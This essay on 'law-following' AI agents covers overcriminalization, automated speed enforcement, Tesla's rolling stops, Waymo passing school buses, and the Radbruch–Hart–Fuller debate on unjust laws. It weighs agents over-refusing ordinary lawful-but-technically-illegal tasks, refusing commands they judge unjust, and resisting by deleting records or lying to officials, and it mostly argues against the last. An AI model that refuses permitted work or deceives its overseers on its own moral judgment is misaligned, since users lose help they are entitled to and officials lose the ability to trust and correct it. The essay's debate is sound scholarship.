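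On the other hand, nobody can design an executive's character. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that bad people are a fact of life, whereas people choose how an AI agent will behave and can refuse to deploy a bad one. Unlike a company, an agent has no shareholders and doesn't need to seek profit or influence for itself.

This difference is smaller in practice because an agent works for someone. If its principal is a fuel company, a loyal agent will pursue the company's profits. If the company wants to weaken a rule on exhaust fumes, the agent will write to every legislator in the country, since that is legal. Developers can prevent this only if they give the agent some standard besides loyalty and the law. GM's managers probably had the freedom Elhauge describes to give up some profit for the public's sake, and they didn't use it. So a developer has to give an agent a reason to do better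 than the law, as well as the freedom to do so.

The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because it includes the harm that companies did within the law but not the harm that the law prevented. Leaded gasoline disappeared from American roads mainly because regulators forced it out, and companies kept selling it in countries that still allowed it. In 2010 Innospec, a chemical company that still made the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia, partly to keep those countries buying it. An agent that did no more than follow the law would have refused to pay the bribes, and the two countries might have stopped using leaded gasoline sooner.

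## Were the laws written to be obeyed to the letter?

In Florida, nearly a third of all speeding tickets are for driving exactly nine miles per hour over the limit, because the fine jumps at ten and lenient officers write down a lower speed than the one they measured.

Critics who look at cases like Florida's argue that a legal floor is too strict for an AI, whereas the earlier objections were that it is too lax. Legislators wrote many laws expecting that people would break them a little and that officials would overlook it, so an agent that obeyed every law to the letter would hold its users to rules that nobody meant to apply in full.

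### Why legislatures write more law than they want enforced

The economist Gary Becker was once late to examine a student at Columbia University and parked illegally because the risk of a fine seemed worth it. In "Crime and Punishment" (1968), he applied the same kind of reasoning to governments. Police, courts and prisons cost money, and punishment hurts people, so a government that tried to catch every offender would often do more harm than good.

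Suppose fare dodgers cost a city's buses $10 million a year. A $1 million team of inspectors would cut the loss to $4 million, for a total cost of $5 million. A $6 million team would cut it to $1 million, for a total cost of $7 million. The city should hire the smaller team and put up with the remaining fare dodging.

This supports critics of the floor less than it seems to, because inspectors are the main expense in enforcing fares, and an agent that won't help anyone dodge a fare doesn't need inspecting. Critics get more support from another part of Becker's theory, in which the net harm of an offense is the harm to everyone else minus the offender's gain. By that measure, if Becker's illegal parking did little harm and let the exam start on time, it was better that he broke the rule.

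Broad rules are also easier to write. A town that bans alcohol in its park doesn't want to stop a couple from opening champagne after their wedding, but listing every harmless case would take pages, so the town relies on the police to use common sense. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who wrote that officials choose some rules for their simplicity, without expecting anyone to enforce them "in their full scope".

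William Stuntz, a Harvard law professor, argued in "The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law" (2001) that hardly anyone with power over criminal law has a reason to make it narrower. Voters reward legislators for being tough on crime, and a law that covers too many people does them little political harm, because prosecutors will leave most of those people alone. Prosecutors like broad, overlapping crimes because they are easier to prove and make defendants more willing to plead guilty. Juries could refuse to convict, but most defendants plead guilty, so their cases never reach a jury.

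The philosopher Douglas Husak called the result "overcriminalization" in a 2008 book of that name. Husak argues that a state should punish people only for wrongful conduct that does or risks real harm, and that it must show conduct meets this standard before making it a crime. Much of American criminal law fails that test. If Husak is right, much of the criminal law isn't part of any moral minimum.

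### How many federal crimes are there?

Nobody knows how many crimes US federal law contains. In the early 1980s, a Justice Department team led by Ronald Gainer spent two years going through some 23,000 pages of statutes and arrived at about 3,000. John Baker, a law professor, added newer crimes to earlier counts and estimated in 2008 that there were at least 4,450. In 2022, GianCarlo Canaparo and colleagues used software to search for the phrases legislators use to create crimes. They found that 1,510 sections of the federal code created at least one crime as of 2019, compared with 1,111 in 1994. Because one section can create several crimes, they estimated a total of 5,199.

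These figures depend heavily on what counts as one crime. A statute that forbids making, selling or owning something could be counted as one crime or three. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants fewer federal crimes, published the two later counts, although the Justice Department had no such motive for its count in the 1980s.

The uncertainty is much worse for regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write. Congress has often made it a crime to break them, and a common guess is that there are 300,000 such crimes. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on overcriminalization, which noted that federal regulations filled more than 175,000 pages and that probably nobody, even at the Justice Department, knew how many crimes they contained. The order gave agencies a year to list these crimes, along with the penalty and required state of mind for each.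 It also discouraged prosecutions of people who hadn't knowingly broken a rule, though it exempted immigration enforcement and national security.

The order didn't repeal any of these crimes, so an AI agent that looked up the regulations the next day would have found the same prohibitions. It would also have found an official statement that the government would rather not prosecute people who break them unknowingly. That leniency doesn't fit the agent very well, since it can read all 175,000 pages and may not be able to claim it didn't know the rules.

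Critics tend to overlook how an agent that knows the law could help ordinary people. A fisherman could end up in court for breaking a rule about the size of his catch that he had never heard of. An agent that knew the rule could warn him before he left the harbor. Whether it should also refuse to book his boat is a separate question.

### The speed-limit experiment

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues published *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which tested how much judgment goes into enforcing even a simple rule. They recorded a car's speed on a commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who were given the driving data, the speed limits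 and two weeks to do the work.

*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) describes an experiment in which one group had to implement "the letter of the law" on speeding and another its intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the speed limit, never by more than 10 miles per hour. The "letter" group issued 498 tickets, an average of one every eight seconds, while the "intent" group issued one.

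The programmers had to answer questions that a police officer with a radar gun seldom faces, such as whether a driver who stays over the limit for thirty sensor readings in a row has committed one offense or thirty. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. It also mentions that the car exceeded the speed limit on hilly roads even with cruise control set exactly to that limit.

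Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

Defenders of law-following AI can fairly reply that the students were working in 2013 and had to turn a law into code, while a language model can read the statute, the court decisions and the local police department's policy on tolerance. But the agent must still choose between what Hartzog called the "law on the books and law on the street", and the instruction to follow the law doesn't specify which.

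Some researchers still want to put the law into code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes checking each of an AI agent's acts against coded provisions, so that the agent's duties change as soon as the law does. One version keeps the ordinary text alongside the code, with its usual legal meaning, which seems wise given the 498 tickets.

Something similar happened in baseball with a rule that seems even simpler. A pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through a zone defined in the rulebook. Major League Baseball started testing pitch-tracking technology to judge this in 2019 and took seven years to settle on a system. Wang, Kamino and colleagues found in *Inside Baseball* (2026) that the zone used in the 2025 trials differed from the one in the rulebook, partly because umpires had never enforced the rulebook's zone exactly. In a 2024 survey, only 8% of players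 and coaches wanted the machine to make every call, while 54% preferred a human umpire whose calls teams could challenge a limited number of times. The league adopted the challenge system for 2026.

### From perfect enforcement to perfect prevention

Legal scholars use "perfect enforcement" to mean preventing or punishing every breach of a rule. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, warned in *The Future of the Internet* (2008) that devices their makers can control remotely bring this closer. One of his examples was a 2006 court order that told EchoStar, a satellite television company that had lost a patent case, to switch off the recording function in most of the boxes already in its customers' homes. An appeals court put the order on hold, but EchoStar could have carried it out remotely. Zittrain is now one of Kolt's co-authors on the legal alignment survey.

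In an article the same year, Christina Mulligan asked when governments should use such technology and when they should limit it. Wang and colleagues summarize three reasons scholars in this debate usually give for leaving some room to break rules: emergencies need human judgment, ordinary life depends on some routine rule-breaking, and disobedience can be productive, for instance by changing the law.

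Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, propose deliberately keeping some inefficiency in law enforcement. They divide enforcement into watching people, deciding whether they are guilty and punishing them, and argue that a city that automates one stage should keep people, or deliberate limits, in the others. If cameras catch every driver who runs a red light, for example, a human could decide who gets a ticket. Hartzog and his colleagues accept that machines are more consistent than people and may reduce abuses of discretion.

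An agent that refuses to break the law goes further than a camera, because it prevents the offense instead of punishing it. Robohub reports that Hartzog thought perfect prevention was even worse than perfect enforcement. A father who speeds to a hospital with a choking child can explain himself to a judge later, but if his car won't go above the limit, the child may die.

For most tasks, a law-following agent is less drastic than this, because it only withholds its help and leaves the choice to the user. If it refuses to send sandwiches to the park, the user can phone the shop. This answer works as long as people can reasonably manage without the agent. It fails for a passenger in a car with no steering wheel, and it would weaken if shops stopped answering the phone because everyone used agents.

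Legislatures have sometimes required manufacturers to build compliance into machines. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) notes that Britain changed the legal definition of a moped in 1977 so that manufacturers had to limit its speed to 30 miles per hour. But when the European Union required speed-limit technology in all new cars from July 2024, it chose a system that drivers can override. Legislators who considered perfect prevention rejected it, so a developer should hesitate to assume that they would want it from an AI.

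### How should a driverless car treat a rule that people bend?

Many drivers who otherwise obey the law exceed speed limits. *Speed Limit* (2023) argues that when a large share of drivers do so, traffic authorities should either reconsider the limit or enforce it properly. Until they do, a driverless car has to either keep to the limit or exceed it as those drivers do.

Suppose traffic is moving at 75 miles per hour on a highway with a limit of 65. A car that obeys the limit takes 74 seconds longer to travel ten miles. The larger worry is safety, since everyone else has to overtake it. A 1964 US government study by David Solomon found that cars traveling much more slowly than average were more likely to crash. Later researchers pointed out that many of those cars had been slowing to turn, so the danger is probably smaller than Solomon found.

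Keeping up with speeding traffic has risks too. A car at 75 mph carries a third more energy into a collision than the same car at 65. Crashes involving speeding killed 11,775 people in the United States in 2023, about 29% of all road deaths. Some of those drivers were going far faster than the traffic around them, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that everything police tolerate is harmless. The law may well be right about speed, even where drivers customarily exceed the limit.

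Tesla's experimental self-driving software copied a custom of many careful human drivers by letting cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the roads were slow and the car detected nobody nearby. American regulators objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars to remove the feature with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

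The regulators' reaction seems less harsh given that Tesla was deciding for every car at once. A rolling stop that is trivial for one driver at an empty crossroads may not be trivial when a company designs it into every car. If each of 54,000 cars rolled through two stop signs a day, they would do so about 39 million times a year. Even if the chance of hitting someone were only one in ten million each time, the cars would hit about four people a year.

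Exceptions for human drivers and self-driving cars also differ politically. A police officer can let a driver off without anyone announcing that stop signs are optional, but a company has to write an exception down before its cars can use it, and a regulator who reads it must then approve or forbid it.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has had trouble in both directions. People complained that its early cars were so cautious that they held up traffic, and in 2025 the company said it had made them more assertive. That September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn, but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. (Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, officers can send a notice to the company instead.)

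The school bus cases were more serious. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars drove past around twenty times in late 2025. Some of these incidents came after a software update that was meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December.

Hardly anyone thinks the rule about stopping for school buses can be bent, but the speed limit on an empty highway is looser in practice. The wording of the two laws doesn't show this difference. Good human drivers learn it from other drivers, the police, and thinking about what could happen to a child.

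### Who bears the burden?

A woman might sell tamales from her kitchen without the permit her city requires. The inspectors know and have never bothered her. An AI agent that refuses to take her orders or post her advertisements because the business is illegal would still work for a restaurant chain whose lawyer arranges permits. A rule that had barely affected either business would then mainly burden the poorer one.

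European privacy law raises the same problem. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues cites research on what would happen if software checked everyone's compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation. Rules that authorities rarely enforce could start to be enforced aggressively, even where legislators never meant them to be. Complying would be harder for a village choir, where a volunteer keeps phone numbers in a spreadsheet, than for a large company with a privacy department.

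The burden also falls only on people who use AI. Many American states require residents to pay tax on things they bought from sellers that didn't charge it, and very few people do. An honest AI tax agent would add the amount to its user's return, while a neighbor who filled in the form by hand would probably leave it out. The user has little cause for complaint, since they owed the money, but if obedience costs money, some people will look for a less scrupulous agent.

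Official discretion is also unfair, because leniency goes to the people officials happen to like. *Man vs. Machine* compares speeding tickets from police officers and automatic cameras in Lafayette, Louisiana, and finds that drivers ticketed by officers were more likely to be Black or female than those ticketed by cameras. The woman selling tamales depends on the goodwill of an inspector, who could close her business tomorrow. An AI that applied the rule to everyone would at least treat her the same as any other vendor.

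Strict obedience might also get bad laws repealed. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew of no better way to get them repealed than to enforce them strictly. If every agent in the city refused to help home cooks, customers might complain and the council might change the permit rule. Idaho similarly changed its rule for cyclists in 1982, letting them treat stop signs as signs to give way.

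However, Grant was thinking of prosecutions, which happen in public, while an AI's refusal happens privately on somebody's phone. The tamale seller may give up, and the council may never learn that she tried. Developers could help by publishing how often their agents refuse because of each law, which would give legislators a list of candidates for repeal.

### Exceptions that the law already contains

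Defenders can reply that anyone who demands literal obedience misreads the law, because the law has its own exceptions. Most American states recognize some form of necessity defense, which can excuse a person who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft that many states have borrowed from, courts should also dismiss a case if the conduct was customarily tolerated or did too little harm to deserve a conviction. Only a few states adopted that provision.

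An agent that followed the law with these exceptions included could drive the choking child to the hospital at 80 miles per hour, which answers the weakest versions of the objection. But a court judges which harm was greater afterwards, with witnesses, while the agent must decide in advance based on what its user says, and users will learn to invent emergencies. A developer could let agents act on necessity only when a life is in danger and the breach is minor. That rule would allow speeding to save the child but not robbing a bank, even if a user claimed it was urgent.

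The exception for trivial breaches has the same problem that Tesla faced. It is based on one person's conduct, but an AI agent's conduct may be repeated by millions of copies.

Reading laws by their purpose doesn't always make them more lenient. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can blame someone who violates the spirit of a law without technically breaking it. An agent that cared about the spirit of the law might let the home cook advertise but refuse to help a company exploit a tax loophole.

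### Can a floor made only of core laws avoid moral judgment?

The defenders' main reply is to limit the floor to the core criminal, constitutional and tort law that O'Keefe and colleagues put first. Under that limit, the agent still won't make the false claim about the missing wine, but a permit rule about sandwiches or tamales probably doesn't bind it.

This answers most of the cases above, but it raises a difficulty for anyone who preferred the law because it spared developers from making moral choices. When O'Keefe and colleagues rank murder above jaywalking, they are comparing how bad the two are. A developer avoiding such comparisons would need some other way to pick out the core.

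| Way of choosing the core | What it would include | What it might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that carry a prison sentence | Selling Smokey Bear toys without permission, for which US law allows six months in prison | Most speeding |
| Laws that the police often enforce | Possession of small amounts of drugs | Illegal surveillance by the police |
| Rules shared by most legal systems | Murder, theft and fraud | Constitutional protections particular to one country |
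| A list written by the legislature | Whatever legislators agree on | Whatever they prefer not to discuss |

Choosing which laws an agent must follow by whether they are enforced would be especially bad for the defenders' purposes, because they want law-following agents above all in government, where officials who break the law often escape punishment. A private agent could sensibly start with the rules most legal systems share, but someone would still have to decide which of the other laws it must follow.

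Limiting the floor to a short list of core laws still leaves open how to read them. The main US anti-hacking statute, which surely belongs on that list for an AI agent, makes it a crime to exceed authorized access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the government argued that this covered a police sergeant who searched a license plate database for money. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, partly because the same reading could make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy. An agent that followed the government's reading in 2020 would have refused harmless requests, such as looking up football scores on a work computer when company policy barred personal use.

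So choosing which laws an agent must follow takes moral judgment, though that judgment plays a smaller role than under value-alignment. A developer who selects from existing laws can't invent a ban on buying veal. The developer can also publish the selection, so that people can argue about it before an agent acts on it. But making the selection still gives the developer real power. If a company left employment law off its list, its agents would help employers underpay their staff, and the company could truthfully advertise them as law-following.

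A legislature would have a better claim to choose which laws AI agents must follow, but it would face the incentives that Stuntz described. Politicians don't want to be known for voting to let AI break the law, so a bill exempting agents from minor offenses would be hard to pass. Starting with a short list of laws that agents must follow and adding to it would be easier, because legislators wouldn't have to vote to excuse a crime.

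## Should an AI obey an unjust law?

Even a short list of core laws can include one that requires a grave wrong. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal marshals to capture people who had escaped from slavery, and anyone who hid them faced up to six months in prison. A developer who defined core laws as those that carried a prison sentence would have included it.

Whether a gravely unjust rule is law is a separate question from whether anyone ought to obey it. Legal positivists think a rule's status as law depends only on its social source, such as a vote in a legislature, while natural law theorists think its moral merit matters too. A positivist can consistently hold that an unjust rule is law and that people shouldn't obey it.

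### The soldier's wife

In 1944 a German soldier, home for a day, criticized Hitler to his wife and said it was a pity that the July 20 assassination attempt had failed. She had been seeing other men and wanted to be rid of him, so she reported his remarks to the local Nazi party leader. A military court sentenced him to death, but after a short imprisonment the authorities sent him back to the front instead.

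After the war, prosecutors charged her with illegally depriving him of his liberty, a crime under the German Criminal Code of 1871, which had stayed in force under the Nazis. She answered that his remarks had been illegal, so she had only brought a criminal to justice. In 1949 the appeal court at Bamberg found her guilty.

German lawyers already had a theory for such cases. Gustav Radbruch, a former justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed from his professorship, argued that the slogan "a law is a law" had left the profession defenseless against criminal statutes. Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, proposed what lawyers now call Radbruch's formula, which has two parts:

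- A properly enacted statute takes precedence even when it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice reaches "an intolerable degree".
- If lawmakers deliberately betray equality, which Radbruch considered the core of justice, the statute was never law in the first place.

Under the first part of Radbruch's formula, many bad laws remain valid. Radbruch thought people need to know where they stand under the law, and that this certainty is part of justice. He also warned of "frightful dangers" in letting people deny that enacted statutes are law, and wanted only a higher court or the legislature to have the power to strike them down. According to Gross (2021), German courts later applied the formula to East German soldiers who had shot people fleeing across the Berlin Wall.

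### Hart, Fuller and a case that both got wrong

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, reported that the Bamberg court had convicted the wife by declaring a Nazi statute void, and objected that this hid a hard choice. Germany could let her go free or punish her for something that was legal when she did it. If it punished her, Hart thought, it should pass an openly retroactive law and admit what it was sacrificing. He preferred to call an unjust law "too evil to be obeyed", which anyone can understand, because calling it too evil to be law starts a philosophical argument.

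Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied that Hart had overlooked how badly the Nazis treated law itself. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) describes a government that retroactively legalized more than seventy killings, was rumored to have secret statutes, and had judges who ignored even Nazi laws when these were inconvenient. It broke what Fuller called the "inner morality of law", standards for how a government makes and applies its rules, such as publishing them and having its courts follow them. In Fuller's view, a dictatorship that strays far enough from these standards no longer has a legal system, so nobody needs to appeal to a "higher law" to reject its statutes.

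Both men were working from a mistaken account of the case. Dyzenhaus explains in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited* that H.O. Pappe soon pointed out that the Bamberg court had not declared the statutes void. The court accepted that a statute could be invalid if it violated natural law, but held that these statutes did not violate it, because they only required people to keep quiet. It convicted the wife because no law obliged her to report her husband and she had used the military court to get rid of him. Hart took the words about the conscience "of all decent human beings" as a verdict on the statute, but they were about her decision to inform. He later acknowledged the correction in a footnote and said readers could treat his version as hypothetical.

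In 1952 the Federal Supreme Court decided a very similar case in a way that is more useful for designing an AI. It held that the military court itself had broken the law. The statute covered public remarks, or private ones that the speaker should have expected to spread, and a man talking to his wife doesn't normally expect that. The death sentence was also out of proportion to the offense. The judges had given in to political pressure instead of applying the statute.

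An agent that read the Nazi statute honestly could therefore have refused to prepare the husband's prosecution without judging the statute morally. But an agent that predicted how the courts would rule, an approach O'Keefe and colleagues consider, would have prepared it, because Nazi courts regularly counted private remarks as public. Honest reading also gives an agent no grounds to refuse when a cruel statute is clear.

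### Where should a designer put the moral test?

Suppose a legislature properly passes a statute canceling the pensions of everyone in an ethnic minority, and an official tells an AI agent to stop the payments. A positivist designer has the agent check first whether the statute is valid and then whether it is too unjust to carry out. The agent finds the statute valid but too unjust, so it refuses. A natural law designer makes the moral test part of the test for validity, so the agent concludes that the statute isn't law and that the official has no authority to give the order.

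Both agents refuse, but they would disagree afterwards about who owns confiscated property. In 1945 a court in Wiesbaden held that the statutes confiscating Jewish property had been void from the moment the Nazis enacted them. If an agent is handling the sale of a confiscated house, then on the Wiesbaden view the seller may never have owned it. The positivist agent would have to say that the seller owns the house until a new law returns it to the family, though the agent could still refuse to help with the sale.

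A developer can't honestly say that the positivist agent always obeys valid law, so the law is not quite a floor for it. The developer of the natural law agent can say this, but only by putting some morality into the definition of "valid". Kolt and colleagues deliberately avoid choosing between theories of law, which is reasonable in a survey of the field. But they expect a well-designed AI to reject laws that support genocide or slavery, and somebody has to decide which test the AI will use to reject them.

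Hart's argument for candor is a good reason to keep the test of legal validity separate from the test of grave injustice. If an agent records "valid law, refused as gravely unjust", outsiders can count these refusals and argue about them. Recording "no legal authority" instead makes a moral judgment look like a technical finding.

German history gives another reason. Gross argues that Radbruch was wrong to blame positivism for the lawyers' failure, and that Hart and Fuller were wrong to accept that it had been influential in Germany. In the 1920s, conservative judges had appealed to rights above the written law to resist the elected legislature, while the positivists mostly defended the republic. The Nazis then rejected the separation of law and morality as a "liberal prejudice" and told judges to follow the "healthy popular sentiment" of the German people. Courts began to treat Jews as legally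 dead, even though nobody had amended the Civil Code's rule that a person keeps legal capacity until death.

Those judges' legal test included a moral one, based on Nazi morality. This shows that such a test protects people only if its morality is right, and that a wrong morality is harder to notice when judges present it as a reading of the law. An AI that interpreted every statute in light of "community values" would have the same weakness. The judges' example doesn't refute natural law theory, since Radbruch's test would have condemned what they did.

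The separate test also has a drawback. *Radbruch and Hart on the Grudge Informer (2002)* argues that Hart never dealt with Radbruch's main concern, the legal position of judges who have to apply criminal statutes. A private citizen can disobey an evil law and leave the question of its validity to others. A judge who says "this is the law, and I won't apply it" seems to be abandoning the job, and Fuller thought that nothing could be more confusing than a court saying this. An AI agent that decides cases for a court would be in the judge's position, but most agents wouldn't be, because they only help someone do something.

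### Is there a duty to obey the law?

Most people assume they have some moral duty to obey the law simply because it is the law. Philosophers have found this duty hard to justify, and the usual justifications become stranger when applied to an AI.

The oldest argument for a duty to obey the law is consent. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison, partly because by living in Athens for so long he has in effect agreed to obey its laws. David Hume objected in 1752 that most people can't easily leave their country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) quotes his comparison of such people to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who supposedly consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. An AI is in a worse position than Hume's passenger, since its developer can also train it to say that it agrees. The developer and the user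 may have consented, but then the duty is theirs.

Another justification is fair play. People who benefit from their neighbors' obedience ought to obey in turn rather than free-ride. A. John Simmons objected in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that most citizens merely receive these benefits, without accepting them in the way that would create an obligation. George Klosko replied that some benefits, such as security, are so important that receiving them is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* notes that the importance of security, rather than fairness, may then create the duty to obey. An AI doesn't need the police to protect its home, but its user does, so fair play is a reason for an agent not to help its user dodge taxes that everyone else pays.

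John Rawls argued that people have a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to do so. Of the grounds for obeying the law, this is the easiest to extend to AI, because it seems to require only the ability to help or damage a just institution. Even if an AI can't have duties, its developer has a duty not to release something that undermines the courts. Simmons objected that such a duty doesn't tie people to their own country, since a Swede has as much reason to support just courts in Norway as in Sweden. This is a problem for a theory of citizenship, but hardly for an AI, which can work in both countries without being a citizen of either.

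Simmons concluded that most people have no general duty to obey the law, although they often have other good reasons to do what it requires. Joseph Raz agreed, and thought this was true even in a just state. In *The Obligation to Obey*, Raz (1985) points out that decent people refrain from murder because it is wrong, and would be insulted to hear that they did so out of respect for the law. So the better a law is, the less people need a duty to obey as a reason to follow it.

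Raz still thought that people often ought to obey particular laws, and that how far they should do so varies from person to person. His three examples come out differently for an AI:

| Raz's example | Why a person should obey | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for dangerous tools | The government's experts know more than the worker does. | Weaker, if the agent knows more than the experts |
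| A ban on barbecues in a damaged beauty spot | The ban can succeed where one person's restraint would achieve nothing. | Stronger, because one design decides for a great many users |
| A law against blocking the road to a nuclear power plant | Lawbreaking encourages others and weakens a fairly just government. | Stronger, because copies could block many roads at once |

An AI has good reasons to obey most laws in a reasonably just country, even if Simmons and Raz are right that there is no general duty to obey the law. But these reasons don't apply when a law is gravely unjust. A duty to support just institutions doesn't require anyone to support slavery, and a government that hunts people isn't using its expertise to make them safer.

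### The judges who hated slavery

Consent is a more convincing reason to obey the law for officials than for ordinary citizens, because officials usually swear an oath. Robert Cover's *Justice Accused* (1975) is about American judges who opposed slavery but enforced the laws that upheld it.

One of them was Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts. In 1836 he freed Med, a girl of about six whose owner had brought her on a visit from New Orleans, because nothing in Massachusetts law allowed anyone to hold her as a slave. But the US Constitution and Congress had made separate rules for people who escaped. In 1851 officials in Boston arrested Thomas Sims, who had escaped from Georgia, and put chains around the courthouse to keep crowds out. Shaw's court upheld the Fugitive Slave Act and refused to release Sims. Marshals took him back to Savannah, where he was publicly whipped.

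Cover noticed that judges like Shaw tended to describe their position in ways that made obedience easier. They stressed how much would collapse if they disobeyed, understated how much choice the law gave them, and said responsibility lay with the people who wrote it. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who reviewed Cover's book, thought the judges had also got the law wrong, because the principles behind the Constitution favored freedom. This answer, though attractive, makes injustice look like a mistake about law. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, observes that Dworkin's theory has trouble accounting for the existence of unjust laws.

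A law-following agent working as a clerk in Boston would have drawn up the papers for Sims's return to slavery. Unlike Shaw, it could truthfully have said that it had no choice, because its developer had decided in advance that it would carry out whatever Congress enacted. That decision would have made it harder for the developer to blame Congress.

### Doing nothing, and doing more than that

The Fugitive Slave Act commanded bad acts by requiring marshals to catch fugitives, and forbade good ones by prohibiting anyone from hiding them. An agent can obey the prohibition or disobey the command by doing nothing, and either way it doesn't hunt anyone. For example, it obeys the prohibition if it declines to book a fugitive's passage to Canada, and it disobeys the command if it declines to search passenger lists for the marshals.

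This suggests a fairly modest rule for developers, under which agents never carry out a gravely unjust command but usually respect a prohibition, even a bad one. The rule would not have helped Sims if he had needed a ticket. It is weakest when doing nothing causes harm. If a law forbids shops to sell food to a minority, an agent that runs a grocery and obeys helps to starve them. The Bamberg court treated laws that only demanded silence as less serious than laws that demanded action, which is hard to accept when the penalty for speaking was death.

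An AI might not even break the law by refusing a command, since the Act placed its main duties on marshals and other people, not on their software. Refusing would become illegal if legislators gave AI agents legal duties of their own, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, and then used this power to command something terrible. But even now, an agent that follows every lawful order would help the marshals unless it had some further standard for refusing.

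Refusing is also different from resisting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Martin Luther's view that Christians must disobey a ruler whose commands conflict with God's, but may not actively resist. Radbruch gives an example that involves both. In 1943 a German soldier guarding prisoners of war deserted, disgusted by how the army treated them. When a sergeant came to arrest him, he shot the sergeant in the back. A prosecutor later dropped the case, but someone can admire the desertion and still be troubled by the shooting.

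For an agent, conscientious refusal means saying openly that it won't do the task. Resistance would include deleting the marshals' records, warning the people on their list or giving the marshals a false address. Many people would now admire a clerk who sent the marshals to the wrong house. It is much harder to want an AI to do the same, because officials who caught it lying couldn't tell whether it had a good reason or was malfunctioning. And if agents deceive people whenever they judge a law unjust enough, a good government can't rely on them either.

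An AI agent loses very little by refusing to obey an unjust law. According to a report that Radbruch quotes, executioners' assistants in Nazi Germany were free to stop at any time, for health reasons or otherwise, yet one of them took part in 931 executions in less than a year and was paid 26,433 marks for it. An AI agent has no such wages to lose and no family for the police to threaten.

However, an AI's refusal can have large effects. If one clerk refuses to process a deportation, a colleague does it, but if every copy of the model that runs the immigration office refuses, deportations may stop across the country. That would be good if the policy were gravely unjust, but alarming if the model had misunderstood an ordinary immigration law.

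### What if the AI is wrong?

The strongest argument for making an AI obey even unjust laws is that the AI may misjudge which laws are unjust. Gravely unjust commands are rare in a decent country, so even an AI that judges most commands correctly can be wrong about most of the ones it considers gravely unjust.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 legal commands is gravely unjust. An agent detects 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others, and it refuses every command it flags. Out of 100,000 legal commands, 100 are gravely unjust and 99,900 aren't.

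Right refusals: 100 × 95% = 95

Wrong refusals: 99,900 × 1% = 999

Share of refusals that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 999) = about 9%

So about ten out of every eleven refusals are mistakes. This result depends heavily on the base rate (how common unjust commands are). The table changes only the base rate and keeps the agent's accuracy the same. Its last column shows how many times worse obeying a gravely unjust command must be than refusing an acceptable one before refusing does more good than always obeying.

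| Gravely unjust commands | Right refusals per 100,000 | Wrong refusals per 100,000 | Share that are right | Break-even ratio of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% | 10.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% | 1.04 |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% | 0.09 |

An agent whose refusals are wrong ten times out of eleven may still be justified in refusing. If a wrong refusal means that a parking fine goes out a day late, then returning someone to slavery is far more than 10.5 times as bad, and the agent should refuse. But some wrong refusals are terrible. An agent in a family court might decide that the state has no right to separate parents from children, and refuse to process an order protecting a girl from a violent father.

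The same figures are a much stronger argument against resistance. An agent that deleted records or deceived officials every time it flagged a command would be wrong about 999 times for every 95 times it was right, and deleted records are harder to fix than a late fine.

A developer can also narrow the test, much as Radbruch did by setting his threshold at intolerable injustice. Suppose a narrower test catches only 60% of gravely unjust commands but wrongly flags just 1 in 10,000 of the rest. If 1 in 1,000 commands is gravely unjust, then out of 100,000 commands the agent makes 60 right refusals and about 10 wrong ones, so about 86% of its refusals are right. But it carries out 40 gravely unjust commands, compared with 5 under the broader test. The broader test prevents 35 more of these but adds about 989 wrong refusals, so it is worth using only if obeying a gravely unjust command is more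 than about 28 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

These sums oversimplify the problem. People disagree bitterly about which commands are gravely unjust, including those on abortion, conscription and immigration, and the sums leave this out. Mistakes also may not be scattered at random, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. The 999 wrong refusals might all involve a single law that voters had just approved.

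The agent doesn't know the base rate either, though it can look for evidence. Fuller thought that the worst injustices under Hitler occurred in the same branches of law where the government had stopped following its own rules. If he was right, an order that rests on a secret decree, or on an interpretation that the statute's wording doesn't support, is more likely to be gravely unjust, and the agent should be more willing to refuse it.

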